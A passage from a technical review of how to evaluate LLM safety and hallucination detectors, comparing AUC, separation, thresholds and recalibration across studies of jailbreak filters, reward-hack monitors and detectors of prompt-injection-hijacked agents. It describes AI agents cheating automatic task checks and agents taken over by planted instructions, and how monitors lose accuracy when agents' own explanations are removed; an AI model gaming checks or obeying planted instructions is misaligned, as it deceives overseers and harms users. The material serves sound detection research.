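When only 5% of responses were unsafe, most of the advantage over the safe centroid disappeared on the human-labelled datasets. The mean of the safe responses differed between the two samples by 0.64 to 1.40 times the distance between the safe and unsafe classes, while the useful difference was only 0.05 times that distance. For a chatbot that rarely gives unsafe responses, labelling about a hundred of them is likely to help more than collecting a large unlabelled sample.

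### Detectors outside the audit

Kadadekar limits the conclusion to cosine similarity to a single safe centroid. It does not cover safety-trained embedding models, dedicated guard models, or density-based one-class detectors, which also use only safe examples but estimate how common each kind of response is among them. All the responses were in English, and the human labels came with the datasets. The confidence intervals do not include the uncertainty from calculating the means on a particular training set. The audit did not test deliberate attacks on the detectors.

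Density-based detectors often use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a response is from the safe mean, relative to how much safe responses vary in that direction. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.944 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.733 for ordinary distance on 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts. The safe and harmful texts in the paper's tests came from different datasets, so the results may partly reflect differences in topic or style.

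Safe examples cannot guarantee a correct ranking for these detectors either, because unsafe responses may look typical. In another test, Ganguly and colleagues used their own safe texts and harmful ones from BeaverTails. A standard detector based on Gaussian distributions had an AUC of 0.25, so it tended to score the harmful texts as more typical than the safe ones. Their own method, which compares each text with its nearest safe neighbours in three embedding models, had an AUC of 0.61 or 0.73, depending on the version.

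The opposite error is flagging harmless text because it is unfamiliar. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) added a Mahalanobis score to a guard model in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. With the threshold set for an FPR of 1% on familiar safe conversations, this raised the average share of failures caught across seven new types from 38.8% to 44.8%. But the combined detector also flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations in Swahili, while the guard model alone flagged none. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the safe examples cut this to 7.6%, so the fix is easy if a developer knows what kind of harmless text is missing.

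*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (Hua, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports similar false alarms in one-class detectors for models that process images and text, and proposes scores that use both benign and malicious examples. *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (2025) likewise measures the Mahalanobis distance to both a safe and a harmful mean.

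Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, use several centroids for each class and score a text by its distances to the nearest harmful and the nearest benign one. They first trained the embedding model to move the two classes apart. On questions and answers from BeaverTails, the detector had an AUC of 0.877, compared with 0.622 for the difference of means in Kadadekar's audit. Part of this gap comes from the training, which raised accuracy by nine percentage points. But the detector's input also included the questions, and Qiu and Li describe no step to match prompts or to prevent the same prompt from appearing in both training and test data. When they trained the detector on other datasets, its AUC on BeaverTails was between 0.63 and 0.74.

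Qiu and Li also tried further training to pull different types of harmful text apart. On BeaverTails, this reduced the separation between harmful and benign texts. The silhouette score, which compares distances within and between classes, fell from 0.80 to 0.45. The centroid detector's AUC fell from 0.877 to 0.833, but the AUC of a logistic regression on the same embeddings fell only from 0.894 to 0.885. The embeddings still contained most of the information needed to rank the texts, despite the much weaker separation.

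## Do similarity detectors keep their AUC and separation on realistic data?

Similarity detectors mostly do not keep their AUC and separation on realistic data. They can have an AUC near 1 and a large separation when researchers build unwanted examples that look different from acceptable ones, for instance by pairing a question with the answer to another question. Both statistics fall, sometimes to near chance, when unwanted and acceptable texts share a topic and most of their wording.

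### Swapped answers and invented answers

In December 2025, Sinha tested similarity scores on hallucinations in systems that look up documents before they answer. The detector averages three scores, all of them higher for answers that fit the source less well:

- one minus the highest cosine similarity between the answer and the source text;
- one minus the probability that the answer follows from the source, according to an entailment model, which is trained to judge whether one text follows from another;
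- the share of the answer's content words that have little overlap with the source.

Two of the four datasets, Natural Questions and HaluEval, gave opposite results at thresholds that caught about 95% of the hallucinations. Sinha made the hallucinations for Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions, by swapping in answers from other documents. ChatGPT wrote the wrong answers in HaluEval.

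| | Natural Questions, swapped answers | HaluEval, answers by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score of hallucinations | 0.493 | 0.332 |
| Mean score of correct answers | 0.110 | 0.302 |
| Separation | 0.383 | 0.030 |
| d′ | about 15 | 0.23 |
| AUC if scores were normal | about 1 | 0.56 |
| FPR with about 95% caught | 0% | 100% |

The separation, d′ and AUC are calculated from the published means and standard deviations. Separation is about 13 times smaller on HaluEval, but d′ is about 65 times smaller, because the scores also vary about five times as much within each class.

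A different threshold could not fix the detector on HaluEval, because its scores rank the answers poorly. At the chosen threshold of 0.060, every correct answer scored above the threshold and about 5% of the hallucinations scored below it, so some hallucinations looked better supported than any correct answer. Raising the threshold removes false alarms but misses more hallucinations at much the same rate. If the scores were normal with equal spread, a d′ of 0.23 would mean the TPR never exceeds the FPR by more than nine percentage points. Sinha's estimate of a 78% FPR with 67% of the hallucinations caught is worse than flagging 67% of all answers at random. The jailbreak detector that missed SAA prompts, by contrast, needed only a slightly lower threshold.

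The judge model, GPT-4o-mini, also caught 67% of the hallucinations, but its FPR was only 7% (95% interval 3% to 14%). Because it outputs only yes or no, the test cannot show what its FPR would be if it had to catch 95%. A revised version of the paper, posted a day later, nevertheless lists the 7% in a column for 95% detection and gives the judge an AUC of 0.94. A yes-or-no judge with an FPR of 7% would have to catch 95% of the hallucinations to reach that AUC. At the 67% this judge caught, its AUC is 0.80, as calculated earlier.

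The revision also reports much higher AUCs for the similarity scores on HaluEval: 0.72 for the embedding score and 0.81 for both the entailment score and the average of all three. The AUC for the average is hard to reconcile with the earlier results. If the FPR is 78% when the TPR is 67%, and 100% when the TPR is 94.5%, the area under the curve can be at most 0.78 × 0.67 + 0.22 × 0.945 = 0.73.

The entailment score may still be a real case of a good AUC with a bad tail. The mean entailment probability was 0.933 for correct answers and 0.415 for hallucinations, a large separation, but some hallucinations had a probability close to 1. To catch 95% of hallucinations, Sinha had to flag every answer below 0.999, including virtually all the correct ones. A developer willing to catch fewer hallucinations might find the score useful.

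The other two datasets contain text that models wrote in the ordinary course of a task. On RAGTruth, a set of answers and summaries by several models including GPT-4, the combined score had an FPR of 88%, barely better than the 95% that random flagging would give. That test had only 65 correct answers, and the interval runs from 77% to 95%. On WikiBio, the GPT-3 biographies, the detector's FPR was 50%, but this was measured on fewer than 20 accurate texts. Sinha says the WikiBio scores are reversed, but the published class means are in the same order as on the other datasets.

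### Errors written to order

Sinha calls the HaluEval hallucinations real, but ChatGPT was told to write most of them. To build *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT a question, its right answer and a source text, and asked for a plausible wrong answer. ChatGPT did this twice under different instructions, then picked the more plausible of the two. The only spontaneous errors are in a separate set of 5,000 responses to general queries, where human annotators found hallucinations in 977 responses. Those queries have no source document, which Sinha's detector needs, so the test almost certainly used the deliberately wrong answers.

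Such answers may carry traces of the instruction that produced them. In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, Marín (2026) found that the cosine similarity between question and answer had an AUC of 0.941 on HaluEval's questions. Yet when Li and colleagues asked ChatGPT to recognise the wrong answers, it was right only 62.6% of the time. Since cosine similarity distinguished the answers so much better than ChatGPT did, it probably reflects something other than truth. It may partly reflect length, because the instruction allowed the wrong answer about five more words than the right one, and the right answer is often only a word or two.

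The AUC of 0.941 also counts against Sinha's broader conclusion that embeddings cannot tell HaluEval's answers apart. The two studies compared the answer with different texts, but Marín also tested a score that uses the source. This score divides the angle between answer and question by the angle between answer and source, and its AUC was 0.78 to 0.82 with five embedding models. The failure Sinha found on HaluEval may be specific to one combined score.

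To get wrong answers without these traces, Marín had a non-expert answer 212 questions from memory, and matched the lengths of the right and wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote plausible false answers to the same questions. The table gives the separation, here the mean similarity to the question of right answers minus that of wrong ones. In brackets is the share of pairs in which the right answer was closer to the question:

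| Embedding model | HaluEval | Person answering from memory | Claude, told to invent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 0.409 (95%) | 0.044 (69%) | 0.027 (73%) |
| mpnet | 0.414 (97%) | 0.049 (78%) | 0.028 (76%) |
| bge-small | 0.265 (97%) | 0.024 (72%) | 0.013 (73%) |
| gte-small | 0.098 (88%) | 0.011 (69%) | 0.006 (74%) |

Separation is eight to eleven times smaller for the person's answers than for HaluEval's. The share of correctly ordered pairs also falls, but stays well above the 50% expected from guessing. Separation is again a poor guide to how well different models rank answers. MiniLM and gte-small both order 69% of the person's pairs correctly, although MiniLM's separation is four times as large. Claude's answers have a smaller separation than the person's in every row, yet three of the four models rank them slightly better. With 212 pairs, these small differences in ranking could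 be due to chance.

Results also depended on the subject. The right answer was closer to the question than the wrong one in 57% of pairs in technical fields where answers follow a template, compared with 88% for questions about how the world works. A wrong account of a database command uses nearly the same phrases as a right one, whereas a wrong account of gene editing used terms from protein folding, which moved its embedding further from the question. Marín's test is limited because all the human answers came from one English speaker, and a person's guesses are not a sample of a deployed model's errors.

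Similarity detectors do even worse on common misconceptions. On TruthfulQA, which pairs each of 817 questions with a true answer and a popular false one, cosine similarity to the question had an AUC of 0.365. The false answers were usually closer to the question, so the ranking was reversed, as it was for some of the safe centroids in Kadadekar's audit. Marín attributes this to training, which gives similar embeddings to texts that occur in similar contexts. "Sydney" fits a question about Australia's capital about as well as "Canberra" does. A logistic regression on the embeddings reached an AUC of 0.731, but Marín attributes that to style, since the true answers are longer and more hedged.

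### Known jailbreaks in four languages

The performance of detectors that measure similarity to stored attacks also depends on the test data. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (Alanova, Minko and colleagues, 2026) scores users' prompts, not model responses, using a codebook, a fixed list of 13,811 English jailbreak prompts. A multilingual model embeds each incoming prompt, and the prompt's score is its highest cosine similarity to any prompt on the list. If the embedding model gives translations similar vectors, an English list should catch attacks in other languages without retraining.

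They tested the detector on English prompts and on machine translations into Russian, Chinese and Arabic. Two of their benchmarks consist mainly of prompt injections (texts meant to override a model's instructions), which often follow familiar templates. JailbreakBench and Aegis 2.0 contain more varied unsafe requests.

| Benchmark | AUC, English | AUC, translated | TPR at an FPR of about 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
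| Prompt-injection-safety | 0.83 | 0.77–0.81 | 20–26% |
| Safe-guard | 0.99 | 0.85–0.88 or 0.98–0.99 | 79–92% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.62 or 0.72 | 0.66–0.70 | 14–23% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.62 | 0.59–0.63 | 3–6% |

Where a cell gives two results, the paper's tables report different values for the same embedding model. For the translated Safe-guard prompts, the higher values are more plausible because the detector caught 83% of one set of Russian translations at the strict threshold. Even if it had ranked the remaining 17% at random, its AUC would have been above 0.90.

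The choice of benchmark mattered more than the language. Alanova and colleagues conclude that similarity works for templated attacks and fails for varied ones. That doesn't fully explain the result on Prompt-injection-safety, where the detector caught only about a quarter of the unsafe prompts at the strict threshold, even though the codebook came from the training part of the same dataset.

The strict thresholds also varied. For English prompts, they were 0.60 on Safe-guard and between 0.78 and 0.79 on the other three benchmarks. Alanova and colleagues propose a single threshold of 0.66 for all languages and say that it keeps the FPR low in most of the translated settings. In their appendix, however, a threshold of 0.67 flags 34.5% of the safe prompts in one Russian translation of Prompt-injection-safety, and a threshold of 0.66 must flag at least as many.

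A similar problem affects their most impressive result, that the filter prevented 96% of successful attacks on Prompt-injection-safety, averaged over languages and three target models. In the test with Russian translations and Qwen3-4B, five attacks succeeded after filtering. These were 62.5% of the unsafe prompts that passed the filter, so only eight of 500 passed, a TPR of 98%. At an FPR of about 1%, the detector caught only 22% of the same kind of prompts. The filter therefore needs a much looser threshold to prevent nearly all of these attacks.

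A longer codebook does not solve the problem. A prompt's score is its highest similarity to any entry, so adding entries can raise the score of any prompt, including a safe one, but never lower it. On the English prompts in Prompt-injection-safety, going from a quarter of the codebook to all of it raised the TPR from 95% to 98% and the FPR from 63% to 80%. A team that extends its codebook has to set the threshold again.

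### An embedding detector and a judge on reward hacks

Developers can also train an embedding model for the task, as Belenky and colleagues did to detect reward hacking, but what the model learns depends on how the training examples were produced. Their data came from *Terminal Wrench*, for which Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) recorded AI agents working on 331 computer tasks with automatic checks that an agent could cheat. They added an instruction to look for ways past the check, which produced 3,632 records of hacks. They compared these with 2,352 records of agents that solved tasks properly without the instruction.

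Bercovich and colleagues had GPT-5.4 read each record and give it a suspicion score from 0 to 1. They repeated this with two edited versions of the hacks, and left the ordinary records as they were. Subtracting the published class means gives the separation:

| Version of the hack records | Separation | AUC | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.781 | 0.968 | 82% |
| Mentions of hacking rewritten | 0.731 | 0.947 | 62% |
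| Agent's comments removed | 0.645 | 0.917 | 44% |

Removing the agent's comments lowered the AUC by only 0.05 and the separation by about a sixth, but nearly halved the TPR.

Belenky and colleagues used the rewritten version. They first dropped 34% of the hacks, because their text still revealed that someone had assigned the agent an adversarial role. They then trained a small encoder to place records far apart if they differed in three respects: whether the agent earned the reward, whether it hacked, and whether it had been told to hack. A logistic regression turns a record's position in the encoder's space into a probability of hacking. The paper's "separation gap" of 0.89 is a difference between average distances in that space, not between mean scores.

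The two detectors therefore score on different scales, but we can still compare them by AUC. One score is a fitted probability, and the other is a number that a language model assigns after reading descriptions of low, medium and high suspicion.

The AUCs given earlier for this study, 0.947 and 0.951, came from different test sets. The full test set of 690 records includes 248 from agents that had been told to hack but did not earn a reward by hacking. Belenky and colleagues left these out when they tested the judge, which gave them a median suspicion of 0.94, compared with 0.05 for ordinary records. On the remaining 442 records, both detectors can be compared directly:

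| Detector | Test records | AUC | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 442 | 0.951 | 71% |
| Embedding detector | 442 | 0.965 | 91% |
| Embedding detector | 690 | 0.947 | 83% |

The standard errors are again about 0.01, so the difference of 0.014 on the 442 records does not show that the embedding detector ranks better. The gap in TPR is larger, with 202 hacks caught against 159. Belenky and colleagues also cite 0.972 as GPT-5.4's AUC as a judge, but in the original data that figure is the AUC for hacks that GPT-5.4 committed.

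In the 442 records, all of the hacks and none of the ordinary records came from agents that had been told to hack, so a detector that recognised only leftover traces of the instruction could score just as well. The 248 excluded records help test for this, because their agents had also received the instruction. AUC is an average over the acceptable records, so the embedding detector's AUC against these 248 alone can be calculated from its AUCs with and without them: (467 × 0.947 − 219 × 0.965)/248, or about 0.93. This is better evidence that the detector recognises hacking than its higher AUC against the 219 ordinary records, which are easier. The judge's high suspicion scores for the same 248 agents may be partly justified, since some of them may have tried to hack and failed.

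The embedding detector also had the advantage of training on hacks by the same three models, produced with the same kind of instruction, although the test tasks were new. The judge had only a written prompt. Belenky and colleagues estimate from prices and power use that the embedding detector costs roughly a ten-thousandth as much as the judge.

Much of the embedding detector's signal comes from the agent's own explanations. When the detector was given only the commands and their output, its AUC dropped from 0.947 to 0.621. A second encoder trained on records of this kind reached 0.763. After another model rewrote the explanations from 30 detected hacks in neutral technical language, the detector still caught 23 of them. Agents that hack without being told to may explain themselves differently, but the dataset contains no such hacks, so neither detector can be tested on them.

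## How should two scoring methods be compared?

To compare two scoring methods, score the same labelled responses with both, compare how well they rank those responses, and then compare their errors at thresholds chosen on other data. The steps, in order, are:

1. Decide how many misses and false alarms are acceptable, and set aside part of the labelled data for choosing thresholds. Keep all responses to one prompt in the same part, or the test will include near copies of the calibration data.
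2. Score the same responses with both methods, so that neither gets an easier test.
3. Make higher scores mean "more likely unwanted" for both. A good method with a reversed scale would otherwise look worse than chance.
4. Plot the scores of each class. A plot shows ties, outliers and clusters of responses near a likely threshold, which AUC and separation can hide.
5. Calculate both AUCs and a confidence interval for the difference between them, because a small difference may be due to chance.
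6. Report d′ alongside AUC. Use raw separation only to compare results for the same method, since different methods have different scales.
7. Choose each method's threshold on the data set aside, then report the TPR and FPR on data like that of deployment. The FPR there often differs from the target.
8. Vary the threshold and report the range in which both error rates stay acceptable, because scores may shift later.

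### Intervals for the difference in AUC

When both methods score the same responses, their sampling errors are correlated. A paired bootstrap accounts for this by calculating both AUCs on each resample and computing a confidence interval from the differences between them. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses 2,000 resamples and keeps the number of responses in each class fixed, so that the rarer class never shrinks by chance.

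Suppose Methods A and B agree on the order of the five unwanted responses and on the order of the five acceptable ones. The difference of 0.08 between their AUCs then has a standard error of 0.07 by DeLong's method, compared with 0.13 if the methods had scored separate sets of responses. Pairing can also widen the interval. If Method B reversed Method A's order within each class, the standard error would be 0.14.

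Even a large test can be imprecise if one class is rare. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) tested four hallucination detectors on 200 answers by a small Llama model. The AUCs ranged from 0.69 to 0.84, but only 12 of the answers were correct, and the intervals overlapped too much to show which detector was best. Overlap between separate intervals does not rule out a difference between two detectors, because a paired interval for the difference in their AUCs can still exclude zero.

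If several responses share a prompt, the bootstrap should draw whole prompts, each with all its responses. Ten answers to one prompt tend to resemble each other, so they carry less information than ten answers to different prompts. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark that ranks language models by their research ideas, measured the effect on 1,200 comparisons in 200 groups of six. Drawing whole groups instead of single comparisons made the bootstrap intervals 11% to 27% wider but did not change the models' ranking.

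These intervals don't include the variation from retraining a detector. *Auditing the Judge* reports that variation separately, with standard deviations of 0.003 to 0.014 between training runs with different random starting values. A lead of 0.01 could therefore disappear after retraining.

Researchers should also decide beforehand how to combine results from several test sets. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), one hallucination detector had the best average AUC, 0.731, over five parts of a dataset. When the researchers pooled the same predictions and calculated a single AUC, its AUC fell to 0.688 and another detector came first with 0.728. Pooling compares scores from detectors trained on different parts of the data, and those scores may be on different scales.

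### BReF and the limits of the mean gap

BReF is a score for finding a language model's parent, the model that its developers modified to make it. In *Beyond QA Matching*, Zeng, Chen and Wu (2026) gave models 971 multiple-choice questions and 13 edited versions of each, such as one with an extra space at the start. They recorded how much each edit changed the log probability a model gave to answers A, B, C and D. To compare two models, BReF takes the 25 questions on which the edits changed both models' log probabilities most. The score is the cosine similarity between the two models' changes, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

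The test covered 22 models with documented parents and 19 candidate parents. This gave 411 pairs of a model and a candidate, of which 22 were true parent pairs, the class to detect. Zeng and colleagues also tested variants of BReF and several other methods on the same pairs, and reversed the sign of scores that measured distance. The mean gap and AUC in the table compare true parent pairs with pairs from different model families:

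| Score | Mean gap | AUC | Parents identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| BReF, 25 questions | 0.435 | 1.0000 | 22 of 22 |
| Same changes, all 971 questions | 0.319 | 0.9995 | 19 of 22 |
| Log-probabilities instead of changes | 0.080 | 0.971 | 19 of 22 |
| Share of identical answers | 0.243 | 0.857 | 14 of 22 |

Zeng and colleagues interpret the mean gap only within a single method, and the last two rows support this. Counting identical answers gives a mean gap three times as large as comparing log-probabilities does, but a much lower AUC and five fewer parents.

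### Pooled ranking and ranking within each case

The variant with all 971 questions made only about four errors in 7,414 comparisons between a true parent pair and a different-family pair, yet it missed three of the 22 parents. This is partly because this AUC leaves out the hardest candidates, relatives from the same family. Even with every wrong candidate included, however, the variant still has a slightly higher AUC than BReF, 0.986 against 0.983.

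The AUC is high because it mostly compares candidates for different models. To identify a model's parent, a score only has to place it above the other candidates for that same model. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, separates the two kinds of comparison:

pooled AUC = λ × AUC within cases + (1 − λ) × AUC between cases,

where λ is the share of positive–negative pairs that come from the same case. In the BReF test a case is one model whose parent is sought, and λ is 1/22, or 4.5%. BReF got all of these within-case comparisons right. The published ranks imply that the variant put the true parent second for two models and third for one, which makes four errors in 389 comparisons. Its AUC within cases is therefore still 0.99, but a single higher-scoring rival is enough to miss a parent.

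The advantage of 25 questions is uncertain, because finding three more of the 22 parents could easily be luck (p = 0.25 by an exact paired test). BReF also found all the parents with 26 or 27 questions, but only 21 with 20 questions and 20 with 30. A test on new models would show whether 25 is a better choice.

The same distinction applies to responses that share a prompt. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions and ten answers to each, where a higher score means that an answer is more likely to be correct. Nine answers to the first question are correct, and all ten score 1. One answer to the second is correct, and all ten score 0. The pooled AUC is 0.9, but correct and wrong answers to the same question get the same score, so the AUC within each question is 0.5.

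Bulut found this pattern in real data. He reconstructed a published method that uses a model's internal activity after four tokens to predict whether it will solve a maths problem. The pooled AUC was 0.849, but the AUC within problems was 0.496. The method's scores apparently reflected how hard each problem was, and did not separate successful from failed attempts at the same problem. Many such studies record only one attempt per problem, so λ is zero and the AUC contains no within-problem comparisons.

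The ranking that matters depends on how the detector is used. A monitor with one threshold for all prompts needs good pooled ranking, while a system that generates several responses to a prompt and sends the safest one needs good ranking within prompts.

### What recalibration changes

Recalibration converts scores into probabilities, using labelled calibration data. Platt scaling does this with a logistic curve,

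p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + bx))),

where x is the score and a and b are fitted to the data. If b is positive, the curve is strictly increasing, so it leaves AUC unchanged but usually changes separation and d′.

Isotonic regression fits a staircase that never goes down. It lists the calibration responses from the lowest score to the highest and gives each a value of 1 if it is unwanted and 0 if it is acceptable. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, it replaces both with their average, and it continues merging neighbours until no value is higher than the next. In Method A, the unwanted response at 0.79 comes just before the acceptable one at 0.80, so both get 0.5. The four responses above them get 1 and the four below get 0. Applied to both methods, this gives:

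| | AUC before | AUC after | Separation before | Separation after | d′ before | d′ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.046 | 0.80 | 2.39 | 3.58 |
| Method B | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 1.77 | 2.19 |

Method A now has the larger separation as well as the higher AUC. Since both methods' scores are now probabilities for the same responses, their separations are on a common scale.

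AUC rises because isotonic regression turns misordered pairs into ties, which earn half credit. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (Berta, Bach and Jordan, 2023) proves that the new ROC curve on the calibration data is the upper hull of the old one, so AUC cannot fall there. AUC can fall on new responses, because isotonic regression's flat steps also create ties between responses that the original scores ordered correctly. The steps leave fewer thresholds to choose from, with only two useful ones left for Method A.

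The figures in the table are too favourable because the same ten responses were used for both fitting and testing. Fitting isotonic regression to a detector's own training data is even worse. *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (2012) points out that if the detector ranks its training data perfectly, isotonic regression will output only 0 and 1.

A developer who recalibrates the scores must convert the threshold too. After Platt scaling, the converted threshold flags the same responses as before, so recalibration creates no better operating point. It does let a team choose a threshold by how harmful false positives are relative to false negatives, but only if later data resemble the calibration data, including in their base rate. Probabilities fitted to data in which half of the responses are unwanted will be far too high for a chatbot with one unwanted response in 1,000.

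Recalibrating the inputs to a score, however, can change the ranking. When Zeng and colleagues made the models' answer probabilities more or less extreme before calculating BReF, BReF identified 21 parents instead of 22 at some settings.

### Choosing a threshold and varying it

Sarmah, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric*, recommend starting from the error rates that the people responsible for a system can tolerate. They then set the threshold on one part of the labelled data and check it on another, preferably with several splits. One option they give is to read the threshold for a target FPR off the ROC curve, which is sound. Another is to use the mean score plus or minus zσ/√n, where z depends on the confidence level, σ is the standard deviation of the scores and n is the number of scores. That formula gives a confidence interval for the mean,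 so with more data the threshold would approach the mean score, regardless of the resulting error rates.

A test at one threshold does not show how much room there is for error. The full threshold sweep in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, mentioned earlier, does. SEAV is the paper's own method of scoring jailbreaks, and StrongREJECT and JADES are existing ones. On 262 responses with human labels, the F1 scores at five thresholds were:

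| Scoring method | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAV | 86% | 92% | 90% | 81% | 81% |
| StrongREJECT | 91% | 92% | 92% | 81% | 61% |
| JADES | 88% | 76% | 46% | 17% | 3% |
| JADES with fact-checking | 88% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 3% |

JADES has an AUC of 0.946, slightly below SEAV's 0.957, but its F1 at a threshold of 0.5 is about half of SEAV's. Most JADES scores are low, so a threshold of 0.05 works much better for it. StrongREJECT is as steady as SEAV up to a threshold of 0.75, and the paired interval for the difference between their AUCs includes zero.

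But a steady F1 can be misleading. The paper also tested whether the methods gave higher scores to instructions with their steps in a workable order. StrongREJECT's F1 stayed between 74% and 80% at all five thresholds, although its AUC was only 0.57. Two thirds of the examples were in the positive class, so flagging everything would give an F1 of 80%. Reporting misses and false alarms separately would show when a high F1 comes from flagging almost everything.

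The acceptable range also depends on which errors a team can tolerate. The table gives the range for Methods A and B under two requirements, with its width in pooled standard deviations in brackets:

| Requirement | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| At most 20% misses and 20% false alarms | 0.78–0.81 (1.6) | 0.25–0.30 (0.2) |
| At most 40% misses and no false alarms | 0.80–0.82 (1.0) | 0.35–0.85 (1.8) |

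Under the first requirement, Method B's range is wider in raw units but much narrower relative to the spread of its scores. Under the second requirement, its range is wider on both measures. A team that sets its requirements after seeing the sweep could make either method look more robust.

### Does the better method stay better?

Of two methods, the one that performs better on familiar data can perform worse on new data. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tested detectors that read records of the tools an AI agent has used, such as email or payment services. The detectors look for sessions in which an attacker's planted instructions have taken control of the agent.

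They trained three detectors on AgentDrift, a synthetic benchmark. The first is a logistic regression on ten features of behaviour, such as the number of tool calls. The second adds counts of each tool, and the third is a small neural network that reads the sequence of calls along with the ten features. Each threshold was the score that flagged 80% of the hijacked sessions in the training data. Abbasi and colleagues then hid the tool names in the test data, to imitate an agent with unfamiliar tools:

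| Detector | AUC, familiar tools | AUC, unfamiliar tools | FPR, familiar tools | FPR, unfamiliar tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28% | 28% |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19% | 66% |
| Sequence of calls | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 74% |

The order of the three AUCs reverses completely when the tools are unfamiliar. The paired intervals for the difference between the last two exclude zero both with familiar tools (+0.043 to +0.071, in favour of the sequence detector) and with unfamiliar ones (−0.129 to −0.096). The order changed when between about half and three quarters of the tool calls still used familiar tools, so a moderate update to an agent's tools could be enough to change it.

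The main cause was that unfamiliar tools produced inputs absent from the detectors' training data. When Abbasi and colleagues randomly hid 20% of the tool names during training, the sequence detector's AUC with unfamiliar tools rose from 0.674 to 0.794, and its FPR stayed at 7% or below. This did not reduce performance on familiar tools, where the AUC was 0.943.

The order of the methods changed again on a second benchmark, AgentDojo, which contains recorded runs of real models. Every detector trained on AgentDrift had an AUC between 0.47 and 0.52 on AgentDojo. Detectors of the same types reached 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo itself, so the task was learnable. The only method that worked on both benchmarks was AlignmentCheck, which prompts a language model to judge whether each of the agent's actions serves the user's request. With an open Llama model, it had an AUC of 0.930 on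 AgentDojo. On AgentDrift its AUC was 0.856, and two of the three trained detectors scored higher, so a developer who tested only on AgentDrift would probably have rejected it.

A scoring method can have a near-perfect AUC on one benchmark and do little better than chance on another. A simple classifier based on the words in each record reached an AUC of 0.999 on AgentDrift but 0.520 on AgentDojo. Both benchmarks contain text that reveals the answer, and searching for five fixed attack phrases reached an AUC of 0.998 on AgentDojo. Including a simple text classifier in a comparison helps show whether a benchmark measures more than the ability to detect such text.

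The realised FPR also depends on which acceptable cases the test contains. On AgentDrift, the detector with tool counts flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of those designed to look suspicious. With 2% of sessions hijacked, its precision would be 12% if the rest were ordinary and 4% if they were designed to look suspicious. A comparison should therefore give the FPR for each kind of harmless session.

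AlignmentCheck still needed a better threshold. With its standard rule and the Llama model, it flagged 90% of hijacked AgentDojo sessions and 17% of harmless ones. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, only about one alert in ten would be correct. Its AUC on AgentDojo may also be somewhat high, because Meta, which released the prompt, had evaluated it on that benchmark. The study covers only one pair of benchmarks, and the reversal between the two logistic regressions did not appear consistently when Abbasi and colleagues held out groups of tasks within AgentDojo.
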